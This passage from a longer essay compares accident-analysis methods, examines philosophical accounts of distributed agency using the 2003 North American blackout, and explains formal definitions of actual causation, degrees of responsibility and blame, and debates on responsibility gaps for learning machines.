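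Several studies have compared methods by applying them to a single accident. Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012) used AcciMap, STAMP and HFACS, a checklist based on the Swiss cheese model, to analyse the 2008 disaster in New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge, where six students and their teacher drowned. The three outputs differed considerably. Underwood and Waterson (2014) applied AcciMap, STAMP and another Swiss cheese method to the 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg in England, and found that all three allowed a system-wide view. STAMP expressed the ideas of systems theory most clearly, but the other two produced more concise results, and they judged the Swiss cheese model still viable. Such comparisons reveal more about the methods' usability than their accuracy, because nobody has an independent list of the true causes, and analysts who use several methods in turn will carry over what they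 learned from the first.

Tests of agreement are more rigorous. Goode, Salmon and colleagues (2017) asked eleven people who run outdoor activities to classify contributing factors from four incident reports, using a scheme designed for AcciMap with 107 specific categories. They repeated the exercise later, and the results for the specific categories were as follows:

| Comparison | Average agreement |
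|---|---|
| The same person on two occasions | 74% |
| Different people, first attempt | 59% |
| Different people, second attempt | 64% |
| Participants and the scheme's designers, first attempt | 68% |
| Participants and the scheme's designers, second attempt | 71% |

The researchers concluded that the scheme was not yet reliable or valid enough. The participants only had to label factors that the researchers had already picked out. Real investigators also have to decide which factors to include, so they would probably agree less.

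STPA did not clearly outperform two other system-based methods of risk assessment when Hulme and colleagues (2022) compared each analyst's results with an expert benchmark and with the same analyst's later results. STPA identified the most risks, but reliability and validity were only weak to moderate for all three methods, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. STPA's reliability and validity may be limited partly because its last step leaves a lot to the analyst's imagination. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure for that step, partly because new users can get stuck and to help reviewers find gaps.

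The choice of accident model can shape an inquiry before it starts. In 2009 Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight Swedish accident investigation manuals. They found that all eight assumed a complex linear model, in which several causes and failed barriers combine but the sequence still runs one way. They sum up the consequence as "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find", and add that organisations then fix what investigators find. The study covered only the manuals, not how investigations were conducted, so it shows what investigators were instructed to look for but only suggests what they would have missed. The MAX illustrates the same problem in safety assessment. A fault tree had places for a broken sensor and a failed computer, but no obvious place for a checklist that didn't match what the pilots saw.

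Analysts who use a system-based model may still find causes mainly in one part of the system. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019), a review by Hulme and colleagues, covered 73 studies published since 1990, of which 43 used HFACS, 20 AcciMap, six STAMP or CAST, and four FRAM. Most of the contributing factors identified in these studies were near the bottom of the system, among staff, equipment and operating procedures. Perhaps most causes are there, but it is at least as likely that the analysts depended on official reports by investigators who had looked mainly there.

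None of these studies counted accidents afterwards, so none shows that a method made anyone safer. Such a study would be hard because serious accidents are rare. Suppose one fleet adopts STPA and has five accidents in a decade, while an identical fleet without it has ten. Even if STPA made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Researchers could count minor incidents instead, but a new method may also change what people report.

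### Would anyone act on a better model?

Ale and Slater worry that elaborate models will not help decision-makers. The closer a model comes to the real system, the harder it is to understand, until analysts need a second, simpler model to explain the first. Real systems also seldom fail, so a faithful simulation will seldom fail either. But they note that a simulation can run much faster than real time, so it may reveal a rare failure before it happens in the real system. This helps only if someone can then work out the cause.

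Ale and Slater's second argument is that many disasters had plain causes that people already knew about. Flammable cladding had already spread several fires before the one at London's Grenfell Tower that killed 72 people in 2017. Eleven people died in a 2005 fire at a prison at Schiphol airport because the builders had left out required fire barriers. Ale and Slater include the Boeing 737 MAX because it violated the old engineering rule against single points of failure. In all these cases, they write, senior managers knew about the violation and put short-term profit first. Managers who ignore a simple warning are unlikely to act on a subtle one. A diagram that spreads the causes over the whole industry may make inaction easier, because a vague finding leaves nobody responsible.

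This is a good warning, but Ale and Slater chose their examples after the disasters. They also insist that nobody can judge how dangerous a deviation is without knowing how often it did no harm. By that standard, we would also need to know how many managers ignored similar warnings without consequence. Regulators, meanwhile, are asking for more analysis. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) reports their concern about how well organisations learn and notes the need for more rigorous work on underlying causes.

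The MAX accidents suggest that simple rules and elaborate analysis are less opposed than Ale and Slater imply. Boeing would have prevented the accidents by applying the rule against single points of failure to MCAS. But the certification process allowed an exception where crews could be expected to cope, and showing that the exception was unsafe required an analysis of what pilots would actually see. Once people accepted this, the remedy was simple. When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, the redesigned MCAS compared both sensors and could push the nose down only once each time they indicated a high angle.

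## Materialist accounts of distributed agency

In Leveson's control diagrams, people, organisations and software control everything else. Some materialist philosophers reject this division. They think that matter is itself active, and that the power to bring something about belongs to groupings of people and things rather than to one actor among them. Their best-known example of such distributed agency is the blackout that hit the United States and Canada on 14 August 2003. An official inquiry investigated the blackout in detail, so we can check the philosophers' account against the engineers'.

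### An afternoon in Ohio

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that the blackout affected an area of 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the American costs range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The trouble started around Cleveland and Akron, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. The day was hot, though demand stayed below the record, and the many air conditioners used a lot of *reactive power*. This is the part of an alternating current that sustains magnetic fields in motors and keeps up the voltage without doing useful work itself. It does not travel far, so power plants near a city have to supply it. The afternoon then went as follows:

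1. **12:15.** MISO, an organisation that oversaw the grid across much of the Midwest, got a bad result from the software that estimated the grid's condition. An analyst fixed the problem, forgot to switch the automatic runs back on, and went to lunch.
2. **13:31.** Eastlake 5, a large generator near Cleveland, shut itself down when its operator tried to get more reactive power out of it.
3. **14:14.** The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. For over an hour, nobody in the room grasped that the computers were not working properly.
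4. **15:05.** The Harding-Chamberlin transmission line touched a tree and disconnected. It was carrying only 44% of its rated load.
5. **15:32.** The Hanna-Juniper line touched a tree at 88% of its rating. A tree-trimming crew was working close enough to see it happen.
6. **15:41.** The Star-South Canton line, which had already touched a tree and recovered earlier that afternoon, disconnected for good.
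7. **16:06.** After a series of smaller lines had failed, the overloaded Sammis-Star line disconnected too, and the cascade began.

By 15:46 the only remaining remedy was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. Nobody tried this, and it may already have been too late. Once the cascade began, protective devices called relays disconnected one line after another, often because they responded to an overload as if it were a short circuit. Within seven minutes, 508 generating units at 265 power plants went offline.

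FirstEnergy had received warnings. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a brief failure of the Star-South Canton line, and the operator dismissed the information because his own system showed nothing wrong. The company's computer staff knew that two servers had failed. They restarted one at 15:08 and did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

The Task Force sorted the causes into four groups:

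- **Poor understanding of the system.** FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had not studied how easily the voltage around Cleveland and Akron could collapse.
- **Poor awareness of the situation.** FirstEnergy's operators did not recognise that their grid was deteriorating.
- **Trees.** FirstEnergy had let them grow too tall under its lines.
- **Weak support from outside.** MISO was using out-of-date data, and it had no joint procedure with the neighbouring coordinator for problems near their common boundary.

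NERC, the industry's standards body, found seven violations of its operating policies, four by FirstEnergy and three by the coordinators, but it had no power to enforce those policies.

The inquiry's definition of "cause" affects any comparison with the philosophers. It begins with a dictionary definition, something that produces an effect, and ties it to the organisations whose duty was to prepare for what could go wrong. It therefore counts the poor management of reactive power as a cause, but says the shortage of reactive power was "not a cause in itself". The same rule would count a failure to trim a tree as a cause, but not the tree itself.

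### Bennett's argument

The political theorist Jane Bennett first published her reading of the blackout in 2005 and returned to it in *Vibrant Matter* (2010). She describes the grid as a mix of elements, including coal, sweat, electromagnetic fields, computer programs, profit motives, legislation, wire and wood, whose cooperation broke down that August.

She calls these ingredients *actants*, a term she takes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. An actant is anything, human or not, that changes the course of events, and we find out what it can do by watching what it does. A tree that disconnects a power line is an actant, as are the American Congress and a stalled alarm program whose silence changed how the operators behaved.

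Her other main term, *assemblage*, comes from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. An assemblage is a grouping of unlike parts that produce effects together while remaining distinct. Bennett adds that no part consistently controls the whole, that some parts nevertheless have much more power than others, and that every assemblage has a limited life. Her argument about the blackout can be put in seven steps:

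1. Anything that makes a difference to what happens has some agency.
2. Nonhuman things, such as trees and electric currents, make such differences.
3. No actant acts alone, because what it can do depends on many others.
4. What the assemblage does is an emergent property.
5. So there is an agency of the assemblage, and human beings are only some of its members.
6. To be fully responsible for an effect, an individual would have to be its independent source, and nobody is.
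7. So we should hesitate before blaming any single person or company, and should look for sources of harm throughout the assemblage.

Steps 2 to 4 are hard to dispute here. Neither an overgrown tree in Ohio nor a stalled computer program could have blacked out New York by itself. Step 1 assumes more than it seems to, because it gives trees agency by definition. Step 6 sets a standard of responsibility that hardly anyone could meet.

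Bennett pays most attention to electricity and the rules for trading it. US legislation in 1992 separated power production from distribution, which greatly increased long-distance trade. Heavily loaded lines use up more reactive power, but power plants had little incentive to produce it because doing so left them with less power to sell. She argues that the result was an unintended shortage of reactive power.

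When the lines along the southern shore of Lake Erie disconnected, the power reversed direction and flowed in a giant loop through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario into Michigan, a route nobody had planned. Bennett writes that electricity sometimes "chooses its path on the spot". This is misleading, since current divides among the available paths according to physical laws, and grid operators use software to calculate where it will go. The loop surprised people because they had not run the calculation for that set of disconnected lines.

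### Efficient and emergent causes

Bennett contrasts *efficient* causality, in which one thing pushes the next like a billiard ball, with *emergent* causality, in which causes and effects act on each other. She takes her account of emergent causality from the political theorist William Connolly. He describes activity at one level that has effects at another, and whose character nobody can know in detail until those effects appear. The effects become part of how the second level is organised, so cause and effect are no longer fully separate. Feedback between the levels then produces the stable result.

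The blackout involved feedback. Each time a line disconnected, the others carried more current, which heated them and made them sag closer to the trees. But for most of the afternoon the effects were predictable. Investigators simulated the grid as it stood after the first line failed, and found that certain further losses would push other lines past their emergency limits. FirstEnergy's software for this kind of analysis was probably running, but nobody consulted it.

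Connolly's description suits the last few minutes better. When the Task Force published its report, it had modelled events in detail only up to 16:10:40, and it warned that later events were so complex that an explanation of them might never be fully proven.

The other source is Hannah Arendt, who argued in her work on totalitarianism that historians should speak of *origins* rather than causes. In her view, the elements of an event probably never cause anything by themselves. They become its origins when they "crystallise", and their history can be traced backwards only after that. For example, investigators of the blackout found the stump of a fourteen-year-old tree in the middle of one power line's path, and for most of those years the tree was not yet an origin of the blackout. But Arendt goes too far if she means that nobody can recognise such elements beforehand, since FirstEnergy's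 inspection flights in 2001 and 2002 recorded many trees that needed clearing.

Bennett instead objects that Arendt still expects human intentions to set off the crystallisation. Bennett thinks anything could set it off.

### DeLanda's kinds of causes

"Emergent causality" covers too many processes to be of much help to an investigator. The philosopher Manuel DeLanda gives a more precise account in *A New Philosophy of Society* (2006), which also builds on Deleuze. He distinguishes several kinds of causes, all of which turn up in the blackout:

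| Kind of cause | Definition | Example from the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The same cause always has the same effect | A short circuit through a tree disconnects the line |
| Threshold | The cause has no effect until it is strong enough | A tree grows for years and does nothing until it comes close enough for an arc |
| Catalysis | The cause is a trigger, and the result depends on what it acts on | A tree contact matters on one line and not on another |
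| Statistical | The cause makes an effect more likely across many cases | Hot, still days in late summer bring more tree contacts |

"Linear" here has a third sense, close to what Wagner called a regular cause. DeLanda's example of catalysis is a hormone that stimulates growth at a plant's tips and inhibits it at the roots. In the blackout, tree contacts also had different effects depending on where they occurred. At 14:02 a tree disconnected the Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio, which, according to the investigators' model, did not affect the lines in FirstEnergy's area. Ninety minutes later, a tree contact on the Hanna-Juniper line forced a large flow of power onto other routes and pushed the Star-South Canton line from about 82% of its normal rating to 120%.

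The first contact did have one indirect effect, which was to further delay MISO in seeing FirstEnergy's problem. MISO's software still listed the Stuart-Atlanta line as in service, so it could not reconcile its measurements. A diagram showing only electrical flows would omit this effect.

DeLanda also holds that the parts of an assemblage keep their identity when they leave it. For example, an engineer can resign from FirstEnergy and join another utility. He contrasts assemblages with organic wholes, whose parts depend on the whole for what they are. A hand severed from a body soon stops working.

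The grid behaved like an assemblage in this sense. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces split off from the failing network, rebalanced supply and demand, and kept their power. Almost all of Québec also kept its power, because its direct-current links to its neighbours passed on the disturbance less readily. These cases suggest that looser connections can limit the spread of a failure, though direct-current links also prevent neighbours from helping instantly when a generator fails.

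### Barad's intra-action

The physicist and philosopher Karen Barad takes nearly the opposite view of parts in *Meeting the Universe Halfway* (2007). Barad uses the term *intra-action* because *interaction* implies that things existed separately beforehand. In intra-action, things acquire definite boundaries and properties only through their relation. Agency then happens within the relation, and neither a person nor an assemblage possesses it.

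Barad takes Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum physics as a model. Light passing through two slits produces stripes on a screen, but the stripes disappear if the apparatus records which slit each particle of light went through. In Bohr's view, "wave" and "particle" describe the light together with the apparatus. Barad extends this view to measurement in general and argues that each measuring practice makes a cut between what is observed and what does the observing, and that a different practice could have put the cut elsewhere.

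Part of this applies to power grids, because whether a line is "overloaded" can depend partly on who is measuring and how. FirstEnergy rated the Sammis-Star line at 1,310 units of load, while MISO and two other neighbouring organisations used an emergency limit of 1,076. A load of 1,200 units would therefore be an overload in MISO's calculations but not in FirstEnergy's.

But the wire's temperature and sag did not depend on anyone's rating. We can accept that categories such as "overload" reflect a measuring practice without accepting that a line and a tree have no definite properties until they meet. DeLanda's view is also more convenient for investigators, who need to ask what would have happened if one part had been different. This is easiest when they can describe that part separately from the rest.

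### Althusser's overdetermination

Materialists debated multiple causes long before Latour. In his essay "Contradiction and Overdetermination" (1962), the French Marxist Louis Althusser asked why a socialist revolution had succeeded in Russia in 1917, when many Marxists had expected one in a more advanced capitalist country. He followed Lenin, who had called Russia the weakest link in the chain of imperialist states.

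Russia combined nearly feudal conditions in the countryside with large modern factories in a few cities. It also had colonial wars, a divided ruling class, a failed revolution in 1905 that served as a rehearsal, and revolutionary leaders with long experience of exile. The French and British governments, which wanted to be rid of the Tsar, unintentionally helped the 1917 revolution. In Althusser's account, the rupture happened because these conflicts fused, since no single one was enough to cause it.

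Althusser called such an event *overdetermined*, a term he borrowed from Freud, who used it for dream images that condense several thoughts. Analytic philosophers use the term in nearly the opposite sense, for an event with more than one *sufficient* cause. Althusser's conditions were each insufficient, so they are closer to Mackie's INUS conditions.

Althusser also ranked the conflicts that combine to produce an event. He wrote that the economy determines events "in the last instance", but that the lonely hour of the last instance never comes. This is hard to test, because if the economy never acts alone, no event can show what it would do by itself. The ranking is still a reason to ask which conflict dominated the others. Bennett, who places herself in a line from Epicurus and Spinoza rather than from Hegel and Marx, says less about that question.

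### What the inquiry missed

In *vibrant food & energy matters*, the environmental theorist Adrian Ivakhiv (2010) doubts that the chapter on the blackout adds much to what others had already said about the event. He writes that a similar analysis of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill would leave us with little idea of how to prevent the next one. He wants accounts that show where systems of accountability break down, so that people can design better ones.

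The engineers' account is also stronger on several points of fact. Investigators checked transaction records and concluded that power flows from long-distance trading, to which Bennett gives an important role, did not contribute to the start of the blackout, though they did influence the path and speed of the later cascade. Just before the first line failed, power passing through the area made up only 10% of the load on the lines around Cleveland and Akron. After the third line failed, cancelling every outside transaction would have reduced the load on the Sammis-Star line by only 4%.

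She also writes that investigators still did not understand why the cascade stopped. The final report explains that disturbances weaken with distance, that dense high-voltage networks absorbed some of the shock, and that some of the separated areas regained their balance.

These mistakes do not refute the theory, since anyone can correct a list of actants, but the theory has no method for finding them. The investigators could change one factor in a simulation of the afternoon and run it again. When they put the Eastlake 5 generator back in service, none of the lines exceeded its emergency limit, even after the first line failed. Restoring the Stuart-Atlanta line changed nothing on FirstEnergy's lines. The generator and the Stuart-Atlanta line both belonged to the assemblage, and only the simulation showed which of them mattered electrically.

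Bennett's argument about reactive power is stronger. The Task Force denied that the shortage was a cause on the basis of its rule about duties, not an experiment. It also argued that because the grid was secure at 15:05, no earlier electrical condition could have been a direct cause. By that reasoning, the flammable material in Mackie's house was not part of the cause either, because the house was safe until the short circuit. The same report calls the loss of Eastlake 5 "a critical step" in the sequence. The Task Force evidently knew that the earlier conditions mattered and reserved the word "cause" for failures that somebody should have prevented.

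Their choice also left out questions about the demand for electricity, which the inquiry treated as given because it held that operators must run the system they have, whatever the conditions. Bennett does examine demand, and counts suburban housing and an energy-intensive way of life among the sources of the blackout. This is probably the best case for her approach. It would not have helped anyone in Ohio decide what to do at 15:05, but it might interest a planner who wonders why a hot afternoon brings a grid so close to its limits.

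Jane Bennett's advice for preventing blackouts is modest compared with her theoretical language. She writes that Congress should have the courage to resist the industry's demands, and that reactive power must "do its part" but cannot travel too far. The second point means that plants should produce reactive power near the cities that use it, which engineers already knew.

### Does distributed agency excuse the utility?

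The media theorist Sean Cubitt (2010), in *Problems with Bennett's Vibrant Matter*, accuses Bennett of arguing that FirstEnergy was not responsible and of leaving out the deregulated energy market. He sees the blackout as a conflict between supplying light and extracting profit. He compares it with California, which had one serious rolling blackout before deregulation and 38 between deregulation and June 2001, when the state regulated its market again.

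A reader correctly replied that Bennett does discuss the market, and quoted her passages on trading and incentives. Cubitt then almost reversed his first complaint, suggesting that perhaps the analysis should go further, drop the individual altogether, along with legal guilt, and study the incompatible demands people make on the system.

His version of the facts has problems too. He says that the fourth cause named by the inquiry was that FirstEnergy persuaded its overseers not to inspect it, but the fourth group of causes concerned the coordinators' poor data and procedures. He concedes that it is hard to show that FirstEnergy moved power around as Enron had in California. Cost-cutting on maintenance is a more plausible charge, but the company's five-year tree-trimming cycle was normal for the industry. A specialist study for the inquiry concluded that the normal practice was itself inadequate,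 which points to a problem larger than one company's greed.

Bennett's position is less forgiving than he suggests. She remarks that FirstEnergy's directors were too eager to conclude that nobody was to blame. But she finds it hard to assign them the "strongest or most punitive" kind of responsibility, because she thinks individuals are "simply incapable of bearing full responsibility for their effects".

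Her claim concerns full responsibility, and few people would hold FirstEnergy fully responsible for the loss of power in Ontario. But accountability usually concerns a narrower duty. After losing a major line, the company had thirty minutes to return its grid to a safe state, and it did not do so. That was a violation regardless of how many other actants were involved. Her argument is compatible with such duties but does not help to identify them, and a company that wants to spread the blame may find it useful. FirstEnergy's spokesman, for example, insisted that any analysis should take account of large unplanned flows of power from elsewhere.

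Bennett replies that spreading agency widens the search for sources of harm rather than ending it, and she names corporate regulation as one place to start reform. She also argues that focusing on evil individuals who must pay for their sins makes it easier to justify vengeance and to use violence as a first resort. Her examples of such individuals are Osama bin Laden, Saddam Hussein and George W. Bush. She therefore considers hesitation about singular blame a "presumptive virtue". She still sees a place for outrage, including her own at the torture of prisoners in Iraq. Ivakhiv notes that she leaves it to political judgement whether to stress distributed agency or play it down to hold particular people to account.

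This advice is sensible the day after a disaster, when the public wants a culprit and nobody knows much. But evidence can overturn a presumption, and by April 2004 investigators had telephone transcripts, line measurements and the remains of the trees, so there was much less reason to hesitate.

### Having effects and acting

The anthropologist Alf Hornborg and the human ecologist Andreas Malm object to the first step of the argument, because they would keep the word "agency" for beings with purposes. Hornborg, whose 2017 article is titled "Artifacts Have Consequences, Not Agency", adds that crediting machines with powers of their own hides the unequal economic relations that make the machines possible. Malm, in *The Progress of This Storm* (2018), is concerned with climate change. Coal has enormous effects when it burns, but people decided to dig it up and burn it, and he fears that attributing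 agency to matter makes those decisions harder to see.

This distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because training, warnings and fines work only on members of an assemblage that can respond to reasons. The neighbouring utility could phone FirstEnergy's operator and give him a reason to check his line, and he might have listened, whereas a tree cannot respond to reasons.

Bennett grants that human beings form intentions and can reflect on their actions. Her first reply is that this ability depends on nonhuman things. She cites the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who argues that conscious reflection began with stone tools, because a tool preserved a record of a past need. Even if he is right, a mind that needed tools to develop can still do things that tools cannot.

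Her second reply is that human agency remains a mystery, so we cannot be sure that nonhuman things work in a qualitatively different way. This argument is weak, because we do not fully understand memory either, and that gives us no reason to suspect that objects such as bricks have it.

She also considers a more modest vocabulary, in which assemblages "self-organise" or participate in effects, but prefers "agency" because it better counters the human habit of underrating everything else. That may make the word useful to her, but it doesn't show that the word is accurate. Her complaint about the usual alternative, "structure", is fairer. Social scientists tend to treat structures as obstacles to human action or the background to it. The current that looped around Lake Erie was neither, but the ordinary word "cause" describes it well enough.

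### Automated systems

Machines that respond to information make it harder to distinguish acting from having effects. A relay that disconnects a healthy line because it registers an overload as a short circuit does more than a tree does, though it cannot consider reasons. Accidents with autonomous vehicles are a more complicated case. In "Automation Interrupted" (2018), the geographer David Bissell takes a materialist approach to these accidents and argues that they transform the material politics of automation. On this view, a crash is a fault for engineers to correct, but it can also change how people, vehicles and institutions relate to one another.

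A fatal crash in Florida in May 2016 shows the uses and limits of such an approach. A Tesla with its driver-assistance system engaged hit a lorry turning across its path. American investigators cited the lorry driver's failure to give way, the car driver's inattention and overreliance on automation, and a design that let him stop paying attention for long periods. His attention depended on both him and the design, so studying either alone would be a mistake. But the investigators reached this conclusion using ordinary causal language, and they identified something specific for each party to change.

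In 2025 and 2026, writers on explainable AI, which tries to show why a model produced a particular output, took up Barad's idea of intra-action. If they are right, the model, the method of explanation and the person who asks produce an explanation together, so it does not simply exist in the model beforehand.

This is partly right. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the bank uses Shapley values to explain why. If it compares the applicant with the average applicant, the explanation may give most weight to her low income. If it compares her with people who got loans, the explanation may give most weight to her debts. As with the solvent fumes, the share assigned to each factor depends on the baseline. But the bank can also raise her income in the application, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again, and whether the model then approves the loan does not depend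 on which explanation she was given.

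## Counterfactual tests and responsibility among many contributors

The bank applies the but-for test when it raises the applicant's income and runs its model again. This test fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose two fires reach a wooden house at the same moment, and either alone would have burned it down. Removing just one fire would not have saved the house, so neither fire passes the test. Analytic philosophers call this *overdetermination*.

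The test also fails if one fire arrives first. Halpern and Pearl note in *Causes and Explanations* that many juries would call the first fire the actual cause, even if the second would certainly have destroyed the house a little later.

### Actual causation

The two computer scientists had published a definition of *actual causation* in 2001 to deal with such cases. It covers the causes of a particular event, as opposed to general truths such as "smoking causes cancer". They revised it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed a simpler version:

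1. Choose variables to describe what happened.
2. Write an equation for each variable that depends on others.
3. Check that the candidate cause and the outcome both occurred.
4. Pick some of the other variables, or none, and hold them at the values they actually had (the *contingency*). Then change the candidate. If the outcome disappears, the candidate passes.
5. Drop anything superfluous. If a lit cigarette started the fire, "dropping the cigarette and sneezing" is not its cause.

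With nothing held fixed, step 4 is just the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

In a model of the case where the first fire arrives before the second, F₁ and F₂ represent whether each fire occurs, and D₁ and D₂ represent whether each fire destroys the house. Each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no. D₁ equals F₁, while D₂ is 1 only if F₂ is 1 and D₁ is 0, because the second fire cannot destroy a house that is already gone. The house burns down if D₁ or D₂ is 1.

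In fact both fires came, so D₁ was 1 and D₂ was 0. If we hold D₂ at 0 and remove the first fire, D₁ becomes 0 and the house stands, so the first fire was an actual cause. If we remove the second fire instead, the house burns whichever variables we hold at their actual values, so the second fire was not a cause.

If the fires arrive together, the model needs only F₁, F₂ and the state of the house. Removing one fire while the other remains does not save the house, but removing both does. Under the 2015 version, the two fires together are therefore the cause, and each is only part of it. The two earlier versions allowed contingencies that never happened. An investigator could suppose there was no second fire, find that whether the house burned then depended on the first, and call the first a cause by itself. The same reasoning applies to the second.

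This freedom to imagine other circumstances led to odd results. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, the two people who voted against her did not cause her victory, but they would count as causes if there were also a third candidate who got no votes. If eight of the winner's supporters had chosen the third candidate, she would have led him by 9 votes to 8, and a vote for him from either of the two would have produced a tie. The 2015 version avoids this because it holds variables only at their actual values.

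### What the model leaves open

Even the 2015 version gives different answers for the same two simultaneous fires, depending on the variables. Halpern shows this with lightning and an arsonist's match in a dry forest, but the house works equally well:

| Variables added to the model | Verdict |
|---|---|
| None | The two fires are jointly the cause |
| "Only the first fire burns", "only the second burns" and "both burn" | Each fire is a cause |
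| "Only the second fire burns" | The first fire is a cause, and the second is not even part of one |

In the last model, "only the second fire burns" was false, so an investigator can hold it false while removing the first fire, and the house then survives. Halpern considers this dependence on the choice of variables a strength, because the choice reflects what the modeller cares about. The last model is suitable if someone wants to know only whether the first fire was involved. But it also favours whoever lit the second fire, and a judge could not use the definition to reject it. The definition is still useful in practice because each side has to write down its assumptions, which the other side can then challenge.

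The definition also covers only models without feedback, in which no variable affects itself through the others. An analyst therefore has to model a bank run as a sequence, with separate variables for each day. This is usually possible, but a long cascade needs many variables, and the analyst has to know the equation for each.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Actual causation is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number. A contributor's *degree of responsibility* is

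1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that contributor. Someone who did not cause the outcome gets 0.

Suppose a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. One voter's choice becomes decisive only if five others switch sides, making the result 6–5. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the original vote was 6–5, each winning voter was already decisive and has a degree of responsibility of 1. For each of the simultaneous fires, it is 1/2.

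The degree of responsibility measures how close the outcome came to depending on one contributor, so the degrees need not add up to 1, as the shares in a Shapley allocation always do. They total 6 for the six winning voters in the close election and about 1.8 for the eleven in the landslide. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check for fault tolerance, since a component with a score of 1 has no working backup.

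Under this measure, adding contributors lowers each one's score only if some are redundant, as in the landslide. People who speak of "diffuse" responsibility often miss this. In the accidents Richard Cook describes, several small failures combine and each is necessary, so each scores 1, however many there are.

The score also depends on which options the model allows, including ones nobody used. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers a voter who controls 1,000 votes and another who controls one. Suppose both cast all their votes for the winner. If the larger voter can split his votes evenly, the smaller one becomes decisive after that single change and scores 1/2. If the larger voter has to cast them as a block, the smaller one can never be decisive and scores 0.

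Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, because a person may not know what an action will do. The degree of blame is the person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by the probability of each. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and nobody knows which rifle has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

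They also describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor did not know about the danger, his degree of blame is 0. It is high if we instead use what he should have known, since the danger was well documented and he could have checked the patient's blood pressure. The formula works with either state of knowledge, and a court has to choose which one to use.

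"Blame" here differs from moral blame. An arsonist who thinks it equally likely that his fire will be the only one and that a second will arrive at the same moment has a degree of blame of ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. If he is certain that his will be the only fire, it is 1. Few people would judge him less harshly because he thought there might be a second fire. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, which moral judgements require.

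### Causes, duties and fault

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate four senses of "responsible", which they adapt from H. L. A. Hart:

- **Causal:** the person or thing was a cause of the outcome.
- **Role:** a task or duty comes with someone's position.
- **Legal:** the law can punish someone or make them pay.
- **Moral:** someone was the author of the outcome, or deserves blame for it.

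For moral authorship, they require that a person caused the outcome, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty or of a general standard of care. Porter and colleagues mention that NHS England's guidance is for investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause", because people associate it with blame. This seems to give up too much, since a nurse can cause an overdose without being to blame, for example by correctly following a badly printed label.

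The law sometimes requires less for liability than morality requires for blame. A negligence claim requires a duty, a breach and harm that the breach caused. But a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been careless, and an employer can be liable for what an employee did. These rules help when many people contributed to the harm, because a victim can get compensation without proving which of them was at fault.

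Companies sometimes try to avoid responsibility by blaming a machine. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares, and the company argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, report that a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt C$812. They warn that the case was unusually simple, with one victim, one clear harm and one website.

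### Many hands, gaps and crumple zones

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this to computing in 1996, since many people and companies build a piece of software. She added that responsibility is also hard to assign because developers treat bugs as inevitable, users blame the computer, and owners disclaim liability.

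Responsibility among many contributors can be hard to assign for two different reasons. Sometimes a person is culpable, but outsiders cannot find out who. Better records help with this, as the telephone transcripts did after the 2003 blackout. In other cases investigators know what everyone did, and nobody did anything bad enough to deserve much blame. Assigning duties clearly can help prevent this next time, though more records would not.

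In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. People are responsible only for what they can control and foresee. A learning machine changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. It would therefore be unjust to hold them responsible, and the machine cannot be held responsible instead. John Danaher later described a narrower *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone for harm done by a robot but nobody deserves to be punished.

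Others deny that there is a problem. Daniel Tigard's "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021) denies that such gaps exist, and Peter Königs has questioned whether they would be troubling if they did. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) surveys this debate and describes Tigard as stressing responsibility for putting things right in future, and Königs as relying on existing institutions to absorb the remaining uncertainty.

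Matthias's argument depends on how precisely a person must foresee the harm. The owner of an aggressive dog cannot predict whom it will bite or when, but he can foresee that it may bite someone, and that is enough to blame him for leaving the gate open. A company that releases an unpredictable machine is often in the same position. The argument is stronger if the company tested the machine carefully and the harm was of a kind that no one had reason to expect. But such harm resembles other unforeseeable accidents, and it isn't obvious that someone must be to blame for every accident.

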